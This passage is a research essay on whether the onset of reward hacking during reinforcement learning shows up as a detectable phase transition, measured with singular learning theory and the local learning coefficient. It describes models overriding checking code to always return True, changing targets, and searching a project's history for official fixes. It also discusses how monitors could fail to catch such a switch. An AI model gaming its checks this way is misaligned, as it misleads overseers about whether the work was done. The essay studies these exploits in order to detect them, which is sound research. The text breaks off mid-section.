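# Is the Onset of Proxy Exploitation a Detectable Phase Transition in the Loss Landscape?

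## What does it mean for proxy exploitation to begin as a phase transition?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer or an action, a program assigns it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use this method to teach language models to write code and solve mathematics problems. The reward is the weak point, because designers rarely have a direct measure of what they want and settle for something they can compute. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings standing in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests standing in for working code.

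The proxy reward is the score used in training. The true reward measures the intended goal and is not used in training. Proxy exploitation, better known as reward hacking, occurs when a model earns a high proxy reward through behaviour that fails the intended goal. In some training runs, a model learns the intended task first and switches to an exploit later. Whether that switch is a phase transition, and whether someone could detect it by inspecting the model's parameters, depends a good deal on what "phase transition" means.

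### Passing the test without solving the puzzle

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment in which a model can earn the proxy reward without earning the true reward. The task is to combine given numbers arithmetically, using each exactly once, to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the answer 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model receives two files, one where it writes its expression and one containing the code that checks it, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code returns True and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target under the rules. A hack is an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

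Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on about 15,600 worked solutions, of which roughly 1.2% cheated. After reinforcement learning, the model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely output, almost exclusively by overriding the check to return True for any input. A related 3-billion-parameter model that was not fine-tuned on those solutions learned a different exploit, changing the target to a number it could reach, and hacked 60.7% of the time.

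Stronger models behave similarly on real software. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard coding problems in an environment that could not leak the answer. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix.

Dating the start of proxy exploitation requires tracking the hack rate, which is the share of sampled outputs that exploit the proxy at a given training step. In Countdown-Code, arithmetic is enough to identify each hack. Most tasks have no such exact check, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a second language model to judge one answer to each of 1,073 prompts. The hack rate is the share of answers that the judge labels a hack. Onset is the training step at which the hack rate first passes a stated threshold. The threshold must be stated because it can affect whether onset appears gradual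 or abrupt. For example, if the hack rate rises from 1% to 10% over a thousand steps and then to 90% in the next fifty, a 2% threshold places onset near the start of the slow rise, while a 50% threshold places it in the middle of the rapid one. If the judge mislabels 2% of honest answers as hacks, any threshold below 2% is also useless.

### A wrong goal under a correct reward

Goal misgeneralization can look much like proxy exploitation from outside, but the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, the agent learned to follow an expert that always took the right order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and kept collecting penalties. It still navigated well, but it had learned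 the goal of following its partner, which had matched the intended goal throughout training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) make this idea precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their running example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese nearly always require the same moves. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the two goals conflict, and suppose that training finds some policy within ε of the best achievable score, with scores running from 0 to 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training can accept a policy that always pursues the wrong goal, because failing in the conflicting mazes lowers its average score by at most ε.

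This is how misgeneralization differs from exploitation. Because the training reward is correct, a misgeneralizing policy can at best match the reward of the intended one. An exploit can earn more reward than the honest solution, so training pushes towards it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the corner a "proxy goal", which is different from a proxy reward. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a flawed reward and a misgeneralized goal can occur together, and treats reward tampering as arguably a case of misgeneralization. Even so, an experiment on cheese in corners is evidence about exploitation only by analogy.

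### The landscape and its flat directions

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The small language model studied in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) has about 3 million of them. For a fixed task, every setting of the parameters has a loss, a number that measures how badly the resulting model does. If there were only two parameters, each setting would be a point on a map, and its loss would be the height of the ground there. The whole surface is called the loss landscape. Training moves the parameters downhill in small, noisy steps. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. A plateau is a stretch of training during which the measured quantity hardly changes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one training step, which lets researchers later examine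 the landscape around that point.

In reinforcement learning, regret serves as the loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) defines regret as the best achievable expected return minus the expected return of the current policy, which is the model's rule for choosing actions. If the reward is a proxy, training reduces regret on the proxy, and the true reward has no effect on the landscape. An exploit is then another region of low regret, often lower than the intended solution, so its regret value doesn't identify it as an exploit. Any geometric warning has to come from the shape of the landscape around it.

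That shape is unusual because many different parameter settings compute the same function. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician interviewed for episode 31 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI risk research, gives a simple example. A ReLU, a common kind of artificial neuron, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. If you double everything that feeds into the neuron and halve the weights that carry its output onwards, the network behaves exactly as before. The same holds for any other positive factor, which gives a whole curve of settings with the same loss. Statisticians call a model singular when its Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitively the model's predictions respond to small parameter changes, cannot be inverted. One direction in which the predictions don't change is enough to make a model singular. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's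 Good* (2020) classes many-layered networks as strictly singular.

Murfet calls such rescalings boring because they exist for every network of this type, whatever it has learned. Other freedom in the parameters depends on the solution. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyses a tiny network that compresses six features into two dimensions. One of its solutions is a pentagon, which leaves out one feature. Another is a hexagon, which represents all six and has a lower loss, but fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this kind of freedom. A lower LLC means more freedom and a simpler solution. Singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in singular models, explains why the LLC should matter.

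### Three things called a phase transition

"Phase transition" most often means a steep change in some behavioural measure over one training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, deliberately applies the term to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal representations without assuming that they are discontinuous or simultaneous. The standard example is grokking. A network learning modular addition fits its training examples early, stays near chance on new examples for a long time, and then improves sharply. When researchers worked out the algorithm such networks end up with and looked for its parts at earlier checkpoints, they found that it had grown gradually while performance on new examples was still near chance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the visible jump, on this view, as "a delayed readout of a slow internal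 change".

In work on reward hacking, "phase transition" has also meant a threshold in model size. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies to control a car joining a highway. The true reward favoured short commutes, while the proxy favoured a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which stranded its passengers but kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast. True reward fell as models grew in five of the nine flawed rewards studied, and in four of those the fall came with a sudden qualitative change in behaviour. The paper cautions that such changes come with little warning. But these results compare separate networks at the end of training, so a sharp threshold in size doesn't show whether the exploit emerged gradually or suddenly within each run.

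The Bayesian phase transition is the only one of the three with a settled mathematical definition. Bayesian learning assigns a weight to every parameter setting instead of moving from one setting to another. These weights form the posterior, and they depend on each setting's prior plausibility and how well it fits the data. In a singular model, the posterior can be concentrated in one region when there is little data and shift rapidly to another once the sample passes a critical size, because accuracy matters more relative to simplicity as the sample grows. A quantity called free energy measures this trade-off. For the toy network above, Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points, and found by sampling that it did so between 600 and 700. This transition occurs as the amount of data increases, not over training steps.

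### Why a jump in the hack rate does not establish a shift of the posterior

Some apparent jumps come from how performance is scored. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many "emergent" abilities are artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer needs 20 correct steps and the chance of getting each step right rises smoothly from 80% to 95%, the chance of a perfect answer goes from about 1% to 36%. Hacks are also all-or-nothing, and many need several steps, so they could show the same kind of jump. Scoring cannot explain everything, according to the survey, because abrupt changes also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations.

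Reinforcement learning has a further source of steep curves. A model is rewarded for an exploit only when it tries it, so a rare exploit gets little reinforcement. Take a model with a single parameter θ that picks the exploit with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and suppose the exploit earns a fixed amount Δ more reward than honest work. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, θ changes at a rate proportional to Δp(1 − p), so p changes at a rate proportional to Δp²(1 − p)², which is about 640 times faster at p = 50% than at p = 1%. A hack rate that starts near zero would stay there for a long time and then rise sharply. Yet no two values of θ give the same policy, and the model has no separate regions for a posterior to jump between.

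When training leaves one plateau and settles on another, Chen and colleagues call the change a dynamical transition. They state that there is "no necessary relation" between this and a Bayesian transition. If a region of high loss separates two solutions, gradient descent can stay at one while the posterior, which weighs all regions at once, shifts to the other. They never saw the pentagon turn into the hexagon during training, although the posterior makes that change. They also propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that the dynamical transitions encountered in training have an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for two.

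The link is less well established outside toy models. Hoogland and colleagues write that the general connection "remains to be understood", and Elliott and colleagues call it conjectural. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) tested whether differences in free energy predict how long a network takes to change solutions, and found mixed evidence. Even for grokking, the most closely studied jump, *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) lists rival accounts, including one that treats it as a slow relaxation like that of glass rather than a phase transition.

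### Four tests

The title question therefore breaks into parts that can have different answers.

For the reasons just given, the hack rate alone cannot show whether the onset is abrupt. A better test is to track, on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the model assigns to the exploit, so that a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand is visible, and to repeat the run with several random seeds.

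Testing whether the geometry changes at the onset requires LLC estimates at closely spaced checkpoints on both sides of it, and the change must be larger than the noise in those estimates. An abrupt onset is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass this test.

A further test is whether that change differs from the change that honest learning produces. The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues tracked went through five stages, with boundaries marked by its LLC curve, while learning ordinary word patterns. The agent that Elliott and colleagues trained showed sharp rises in the LLC as it got better at reaching the cheese it was supposed to reach. A monitor that reacts to any such movement would raise an alarm whenever a model learned something. The natural control is a second run from the same checkpoint with the loophole closed, for instance with a checking file that the model cannot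 edit.

It is unclear whether the change comes early enough to act on. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective: researchers find a change in the curve after training and match it to an event they already know about, and nobody has yet demonstrated a prediction in advance. A useful warning would need a rule, fixed before the run, for when to raise an alarm. It would also have to work better than the simpler method of sampling a few hundred outputs at each checkpoint and looking for hacks.

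## What does singular learning theory predict about a switch to an exploit?

To set an alarm before a training run starts, we need to know what should change in the loss landscape and in which direction. Singular learning theory compares solutions by their loss and their local learning coefficient, λ.

### Simplicity as volume

Take a solution w* at the bottom of a basin and pick a small tolerance ε. Around w* lies a set of parameters whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε shrinks the volume shrinks too, and λ records how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ as the exponent in

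V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c does not depend on ε. In some landscapes a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side, but λ stays the same.

Small examples show how the exponent λ depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is u², the parameters within tolerance run from −√ε to √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is u⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The u⁴ basin is flatter, so its interval is wider: 0.2 at ε = 0.0001, compared with 0.02 for u². If the loss is u² but there is also a parameter v that the network does not use, free to range from −1 to 1, the interval becomes a strip of area 4ε^(1/2). λ is still 1/2, so the unused parameter adds nothing to it. If v affected the loss as much as u does, with loss u² + v², the region would be a disc of area πε and λ would be 1.

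A basin that curves upwards in all d directions has λ = d/2, which would be 1.5 million for a network with 3 million parameters. But a neural network has many flat directions, so its λ can be far lower. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. They prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. By contrast, rescaling a network's weights without altering its behaviour changes some older, curvature-based measures of flatness.

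A solution can be simple in this sense and still take a long description. Lau and colleagues constructed a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 and output w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0 the term w⁸ is so flat that the model stays close to the lookup table over a wide range of w, which gives λ = 1/16. The identity function, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2, so the lookup table is the simpler solution in this model. They call the example contrived and suspect that λ tracks something less arbitrary in real networks. Even so, an exploit's short description is not enough to show that it has a low λ. Overriding a check so that it returns True takes one line of code, but that alone doesn't establish whether a network that does so has a lower λ than one that solves the puzzle.

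### The free energy formula

For a region U of parameter space around w*, the free energy after n data points is

F(U) = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over U, L is the loss on the data, and φ is the prior, the weight each parameter setting has before any data arrive. The posterior weight of U is proportional to exp(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy has the most weight.

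A rough argument shows where λ enters. A parameter whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contributes almost nothing to the integral, because the exponential crushes it. What remains is about exp(−nL(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), and that volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n.

Watanabe proved a precise version of this formula, in which the omitted terms grow more slowly than log n and include a constant that depends on the prior.

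Suppose now that a simple solution competes with a more complex one that has a lower loss. Let δL be the amount by which the complex solution lowers the loss, and δλ the amount by which it raises λ. The free energy of the simple solution minus that of the complex one is

nδL − δλ log n.

While n is small this is negative, and the simple solution has more weight. Since n eventually outgrows log n, the sign must flip, and it does so at the critical size n* that satisfies

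n*/log n* = δλ/δL.

Elliott and colleagues trained a gridworld agent, which moves around a small grid in search of cheese, and estimated a gap in λ of roughly 100 between its first two stages of learning. If δλ = 100 and δL = 0.05, then δλ/δL is 2,000 and n* is about 19,800. Posterior weight shifts very sharply around n* because it depends exponentially on free energy. At 1% below n*, the simple solution has about 7,000 times the weight of the complex one, and at 1% above, the complex solution leads by about the same factor.

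The omitted terms can matter when n is small. In the toy network of Chen and colleagues, the pentagon has λ = 7 and the hexagon has λ = 8.5, and the hexagon lowers the loss by about 0.021. With only the two leading terms, the predicted critical size is about 445. Their prediction of about 600, which matched their samples, also included a constant from the prior. They warn that the formula is asymptotic but any comparison of solutions uses a finite n, and that theory alone may not settle whether the formula holds at a given n.

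### From loss to regret

In supervised learning, the natural likelihood is the probability that the model gives to the correct labels. Reinforcement learning has only a reward, so Elliott and colleagues define a likelihood using a principle from control theory, which makes probability fall exponentially with cost. Their data points are trajectories, each a full record of one episode. A trajectory's cost is the best achievable expected return from its starting state minus the return it earned.

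There is a complication, because the data depend on who collected them. Judging a candidate policy means using trajectories that other policies produced, usually earlier checkpoints in the same run. Importance weights correct for this. Each trajectory counts in proportion to how likely the candidate is to produce it, divided by how likely the policy that produced it was. If an old checkpoint produced a certain sequence of actions one time in 1,000 and the candidate would produce it one time in 10, the trajectory counts 100 times. The environment's own probabilities appear in both numbers and cancel, so the ratio needs only the two policies' action probabilities. The weighted average cost, G_n(w), is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's regret, and the generalized posterior is

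p(w | data) ∝ exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w).

This has the form of the ordinary posterior, with regret in place of loss. Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula carries over. To leading order, F ≈ nG + λ log n, where the geometry of the regret now determines λ, and the critical size n* for two competing policies satisfies n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

The main assumption is that no reachable trajectory has a return above the optimal expected return from its starting state. This holds when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, because some policy could then repeat any given trajectory with certainty, and no policy's return can exceed the optimum. The assumption can fail when the environment is random. For example, if the best move leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0, the optimal expected return is 0.5, but a trajectory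 that reaches the first state has a return of 1. The assumption fits a language model that writes a single answer fairly well, because the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. It fits an agent working on a live computer network less well, because the same command can have different results.

The theorem requires a further condition at local minima of the regret that are not global. This matters for a switch from an intended solution to an exploit, because if the exploit earns the highest proxy reward, the intended solution can be at most a local minimum. Roughly, the condition is that any small parameter change that alters how often the policy produces a given suboptimal trajectory must raise the regret to match. Honest behaviour can easily violate this. When an exploit outscores every honest answer, all honest answers are suboptimal, and shifting probability from one honest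 wording to another with the same score changes how often each is produced without changing the regret. Elliott and colleagues say that the condition "must be verified" at such minima. They also note that the formula holds without it if the exact regret replaces the estimate from samples, and a comparison of exploits with intended solutions can use that version.

### Four ways an exploit can compare with the intended solution

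Elliott and colleagues discuss reward hacking only briefly. The four cases below are inferred from their formula and are not published results. In each case, the proxy scores both solutions.

| The exploit, compared with the intended solution | Posterior weight as n grows | Proxy regret at the switch | λ at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better score, more complex | Moves from the intended solution to the exploit at n* | Falls | Rises |
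| Better score, no more complex | Favours the exploit at every n, to leading order | Falls, if training switches late | Stays level or falls |
| Equal score, simpler | Favours the exploit more and more | Stays level | Falls |
| Worse score, simpler | Moves from the exploit to the intended solution at n* | Falls | Rises |

**If the exploit scores better but is more complex**, the leading terms of the formula predict honest behaviour first and an abrupt change to exploitation later. This is the only case in which they do. An exploit that requires several coordinated steps, such as finding the checking code, editing it and leaving the rest of the answer looking normal, might fit this case. The critical size grows as the honest policy's score improves, so the formula predicts that better honest performance postpones the switch. For example, if the exploit always earns the full reward of 1 and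 δλ is 100, the critical size is about 1,900 when the honest policy succeeds 60% of the time, 19,800 at 95% and 117,000 at 99%.

That pattern would be weak evidence for the theory. In the one-parameter model of a policy that chooses between honest work and an exploit, the speed of the change is proportional to the exploit's advantage, so reducing the advantage from 0.05 to 0.01 makes the onset come five times later. Under the free energy formula, it comes about 5.9 times later. These two predictions would be hard to distinguish in noisy training runs. A better experiment would hold the scores and the exploit's starting probability fixed and vary only the exploit's λ.

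**The exploit scores better and is no more complex.** Its regret is lower and its complexity is no higher, so its free energy is lower from the start and there is no critical size. Chen and colleagues show more generally that if the loss falls, the leading terms give a critical size only when λ rises. An exploit that does the same thing whatever the question, such as overriding the check on every input, is a plausible example, subject to the warning about short descriptions. If such an exploit appears late in training, the leading terms cannot explain the delay. Most likely, the model had not tried the exploit earlier, or gradient steps had not yet made it common.

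The prior can also produce a switch to an exploit, so even a true Bayesian transition can happen with no change in λ. Changing the prior can delay or remove a transition (Elliott et al.). In fine-tuning, a natural prior would put most of its weight near the pretrained model, which would add a fixed penalty to the free energy of an exploit far from that model. Suppose the penalty is 990 and the exploit improves the score by 0.05 with no difference in λ. The posterior then switches at n = 990/0.05 = 19,800, the same critical size as in the example with δλ = 100.

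**An exploit can score the same and be simpler.** In Countdown-Code the proxy reward is either 1 or 0, so a model that solves every puzzle gets the same score as one that overrides the check. Because their regret is equal, only λ matters, and the posterior odds in favour of the simpler solution grow as n^δλ. Ignoring constants, δλ = 1 gives odds of 100 to 1 at n = 100 and 1,000 to 1 at n = 1,000. The posterior favours the same solution more strongly as n grows, so there is no phase transition. If training followed this pattern, the reward curve would stay level while λ fell.

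Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, studied a supervised task with this structure. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of brackets. The training data contained no incorrectly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Testing a network on strings of the missing type shows which rule it learned, because a network that counts accepts them all. Across 100 networks, average accuracy on those strings was 31%, and most networks had learned to count.

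The researchers then added training strings that they expected to raise λ for the nesting solution. Measured λ rose for nesting and barely changed for counting, and all 100 newly trained networks learned to count. A different set of strings shifted the results towards nesting and raised average accuracy to 50%. The researchers had meant these strings to raise λ for counting, but λ fell for both solutions, and it fell further for nesting. The experiment is good evidence that λ helps to predict which of two equally accurate solutions ordinary training reaches. However, it compares networks at the end of training and does not show one network switching from nesting to counting. The labels were also correct throughout, which makes counting an example of misgeneralization.

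Some theory describes how a switch between tied solutions could happen. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a version of gradient descent that adds random noise at each step. Along a connected set of equally good minima, the noise pulls the parameters towards the more singular parts, and the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. Tied policies could well form such a connected set, because if honest work and the exploit both earn full reward, so does a policy that hacks 1% or 50% of the time. This does not guarantee that a network's parameters offer a continuous path through those mixtures. The result also concerns exact minima under added noise, not the update rules that developers use for language models.

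A fall in λ would not be specific to hacking. In Elliott and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the agents' estimated λ declined gradually late in training while their behaviour hardly changed.

If the shortcut scores worse than the intended solution but is simpler, it comes first. It has most of the posterior weight while the sample size n is below the critical size, and loses it to the intended solution afterwards. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes this case with a simple, misaligned solution and a complex, aligned one. It argues that training could spend a long time at the misaligned solution, and possibly remain there, even if the training data single out the aligned behaviour as the best. It cites experiments on transformers that learned a regression task, where training first approached a solution with lower estimated λ and higher loss,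 then moved to one with higher λ and lower loss. In that example the early, simpler solution generalized and the later one did not, so simpler is not always worse.

Whether the shortcut disappears in practice depends on when training stops. At n = 1,000,000, n/log n is about 72,000, so a shortcut that gives up 0.001 of the reward would still have more weight than the intended solution if its λ were lower by more than 72. Elliott and colleagues apply similar reasoning to reward models, which are networks that learn from human preferences to score answers. A reward model may learn a rule such as "longer responses are better" if the rule fits the preference data nearly as well as a more complex notion of quality. When developers then train a policy against that reward model, the shortcut is part of the proxy. Padding an answer now raises the policy's score, which puts the exploit in one of the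 first two cases.

The same exploit can also move from one case to another during a single run. When an honest model solves 60% of its puzzles, overriding the check improves its proxy reward by 0.4. Once the model solves all of them, overriding the check no longer improves the reward, and only the difference in λ remains.

### The true reward does not appear in the formula

When a model switches to a more complex exploit that scores better, regret falls and λ rises. The same changes occur when a model learns successfully, or when it abandons an early shortcut and starts doing the task. These changes alone therefore don't distinguish the start of hacking from its end or from useful learning.

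Refining the estimate cannot fix this. Two developers could train the same network from the same starting point with the same proxy, where one wants behaviour A and regards B as cheating, and the other wants the reverse. Their training runs would be identical, and so would every λ curve computed from the proxy. If the network moves from A to B, only the first developer should raise an alarm, but any method that uses only the proxy landscape must give both developers the same answer.

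Information about the intended task has to come from another source, such as the control run with the loophole closed or a small set of cases with trusted scores. Computing λ from a trusted reward would usually not work, because λ describes the neighbourhood of a minimum, and a policy that has switched to an exploit will usually not be at a minimum of the true regret. The computation would still produce a number there, but the theory's interpretation of λ would not apply to it.

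Two of the four cases have a distinctive pattern. Ordinary progress from simple to complex solutions is a poor explanation if λ falls while the proxy reward stays level, or if the reward jumps and λ does not rise. Neither pattern proves that the model is hacking, because a network can also find a simpler way to do the intended task.

### From the posterior to a training run

These predictions describe a Bayesian posterior, and nobody has proved that gradient training follows one. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview for mathematicians, calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but "not directly for stochastic gradient descent". It adds that the two are closer than they look, because Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent and many other training methods as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. That connection between update rules does not establish that a network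 will leave one solution for another when the posterior does.

The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues is the most explicit proposal for linking transitions in training to transitions in the posterior. Under this hypothesis, a transition in training implies one in the posterior, but not the reverse. We therefore cannot use a critical sample size to predict whether or when a training run will switch.

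If the hypothesis holds for exploits, an abrupt onset that lowers the proxy regret should normally come with a rise in λ, which experiments could check. In the toy network, the estimate of λ rose in every dynamical transition that Chen and colleagues observed. An abrupt onset without a rise would count against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because a constant such as the penalty of 990 can produce a posterior transition on its own. Chen and colleagues ran into this difficulty with two transitions, for which their analysis was inconclusive. Both would occur at small n, where the constants matter most.

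The mixed evidence on timing in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory* comes from two small experiments. Its author, Anish Lakkapragada, trained 500 networks on modular addition, and 168 of them grokked. In those 168, the time to grok varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was weak. In the toy superposition model, even the direction of the slope depended on how he identified the transitions.

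There is also no known way to convert n into training steps. Elliott and colleagues suggest counting every trajectory seen so far, which is the batch size times the number of steps. Their gridworld agent trained in 9,600 environments in parallel, so by this count n would reach a critical size of 19,800 by the third gradient step. They offer the correspondence for qualitative predictions and leave the exact relation open.

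The need for exploration makes training differ even more from the posterior, because an exploit adds nothing to the gradient if no sampled trajectory contains it. If a policy tries the exploit once in a million trajectories on average, there is a 98% chance that it will not appear in the first 19,800.

The generalized posterior can put weight on an exploit that the training run has never encountered, when gradient descent has no information about it. This is because the posterior's regret estimate is an average over the trajectories seen so far, weighted by how likely the candidate policy is to produce them. A candidate that would produce almost none of them has weights close to 0, so its estimated regret is also close to 0, the best possible value. Untried behaviour in effect counts as optimal until samples show otherwise.

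Finally, the formula compares minima, and an honest policy that could reach a loophole may not be at a minimum. If the policy gives the exploit even a tiny probability, and a small parameter change would raise that probability without other effects, that change improves the expected proxy reward. The policy is then on a very gentle slope that looks like a plateau, and the critical size does not affect when that apparent plateau ends.

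## How is the learning coefficient estimated, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

The predictions above treat λ as a known number, but nobody can calculate it exactly for a language model. The only general exact method comes from algebraic geometry, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) calls it intractable in general. Researchers instead estimate λ by shifting a checkpoint's parameters at random many times and recording how much the loss rises. A small rise means that many nearby settings work almost as well, which suggests a low λ.

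### From sampled losses to a coefficient

Lau and colleagues define the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at the checkpoint).

Here n is the number of data points, and β is the inverse temperature, which controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. They set β = 1/log n. With 5,475 data points, nβ is about 636, so if the samples' average loss is 0.1 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is about 64.

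A one-parameter example shows why this recovers λ. If the excess loss is u², then u has probability density proportional to exp(−tu²), where t = nβ. This is a bell curve centered at zero with variance 1/(2t), so the average excess loss is 1/(2t). Multiplying by t gives 1/2, the correct λ. If the excess loss is u⁴, its average is 1/(4t), and multiplying by t gives 1/4, which is also correct.

The general argument uses the free energy, which is approximately tL(w*) + λ log t. Its rate of change with t equals the average sampled loss, which is therefore about L(w*) + λ/t. The estimator solves this for λ, and the result is exact only in the limit of large t. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculated that for the loss u²v², whose λ is 1/2, the estimator gives about 0.43 at t = 10,000 in a loosely localized example, even with perfect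 sampling.

### Sampling near a checkpoint

Exact sampling is out of reach for a large network, so researchers usually use SGLD, the noisy gradient descent described earlier. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start at the checkpoint w*.
2. Pick a small random batch of data and compute the gradient of its loss at the current parameters w.
3. Replace w with w − (η/2)[nβ × gradient + γ(w − w*)] + √η × noise. Here η is the step size, γ is the localization strength, and the noise is a fresh standard normal number for each parameter.
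4. Repeat for several hundred steps. Discard the early ones (the burn-in) and record the loss at the rest.
5. Run the whole process again from w* with different noise. Each run is a chain. Average the recorded losses over all chains and put the result into the formula for λ̂.

The noise pushes the parameters away from the checkpoint, the localization term pulls them back, and the gradient steers them towards low loss. The samples carry information about the landscape only if the gradient noticeably affects where they end up.

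Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* how the settings affect the estimate. If the step size is too small, the parameters barely leave the checkpoint and λ̂ stays near 0. If it is too large, the samples spread too widely and the chain can become unstable. A higher inverse temperature keeps the samples closer to the minimum and reduces bias, but makes the estimate noisier. If the inverse temperature is too low, a chain can cross into a neighbouring basin and measure the wrong solution. Localization helps prevent that but also changes the distribution being sampled, so they recommend raising nβ before adding localization.

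Running several chains shows how much the estimate depends on chance, and burn-in gives each chain time to settle. Cullen and colleagues describe four to eight chains as typical, each with 100 to 500 burn-in steps and 200 to 1,000 recorded samples. Consecutive samples are similar, so 1,000 of them contain much less information than 1,000 independent draws.

Lau and colleagues save time by recording the loss on the same small batch they use to compute the gradient. This makes SGLD practical for large networks, but it makes each recorded loss noisy.

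### Networks with a known coefficient

The original evidence for the method comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Many combinations of matrices have the same product and so compute the same function, which makes the minima highly degenerate. Mathematicians have derived λ for these networks, so researchers can check the estimates against it.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) reports that the estimates match the theoretical values across that range. They also compared SGLD with an older sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a small network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, the two methods agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD was much faster on the larger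 datasets.

The theoretical value in these tests is the lowest λ among all the network's global minima, but the researchers estimated λ at a randomly chosen minimum, so theory gave only a lower bound on the true value there. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but did not know that they were.

Hitchcock and Hoogland closed this gap by constructing minima whose λ they could compute. They built the most degenerate kind of minimum in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and more typical minima in networks of up to about 10,000. They then tested five samplers at different step sizes.

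Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size. But with plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD was accurate over a wider range of settings and varied less between runs. It gives each parameter its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large.

It also fails more visibly. When its step size is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude, or the calculation returns no number. On attention heads in a small language model, plain SGLD could instead return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning. That is a serious problem for a monitor, because the true λ of a language model is unknown, so nobody can check the estimates against it.

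Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. It would therefore exaggerate the fall in λ if training moved a network from a typical minimum to a very degenerate one. Two of the four cases in the last section involve a fall in λ or no rise, so this bias could affect which case a switch appears to fit.

Nobody has proved that SGLD samples correctly in such landscapes. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from a minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so any such network with more than one layer violates that assumption. The accurate results are empirical and lack a theoretical explanation. They also come from exact minima that the researchers constructed, while a checkpoint from an ordinary training run may not be at a minimum.

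### One trained model, very different estimates

Cullen and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient of a single trained network, varying only the sampler's localization strength (γ) and step size. The estimates differed by orders of magnitude and were log-linearly related to γ.

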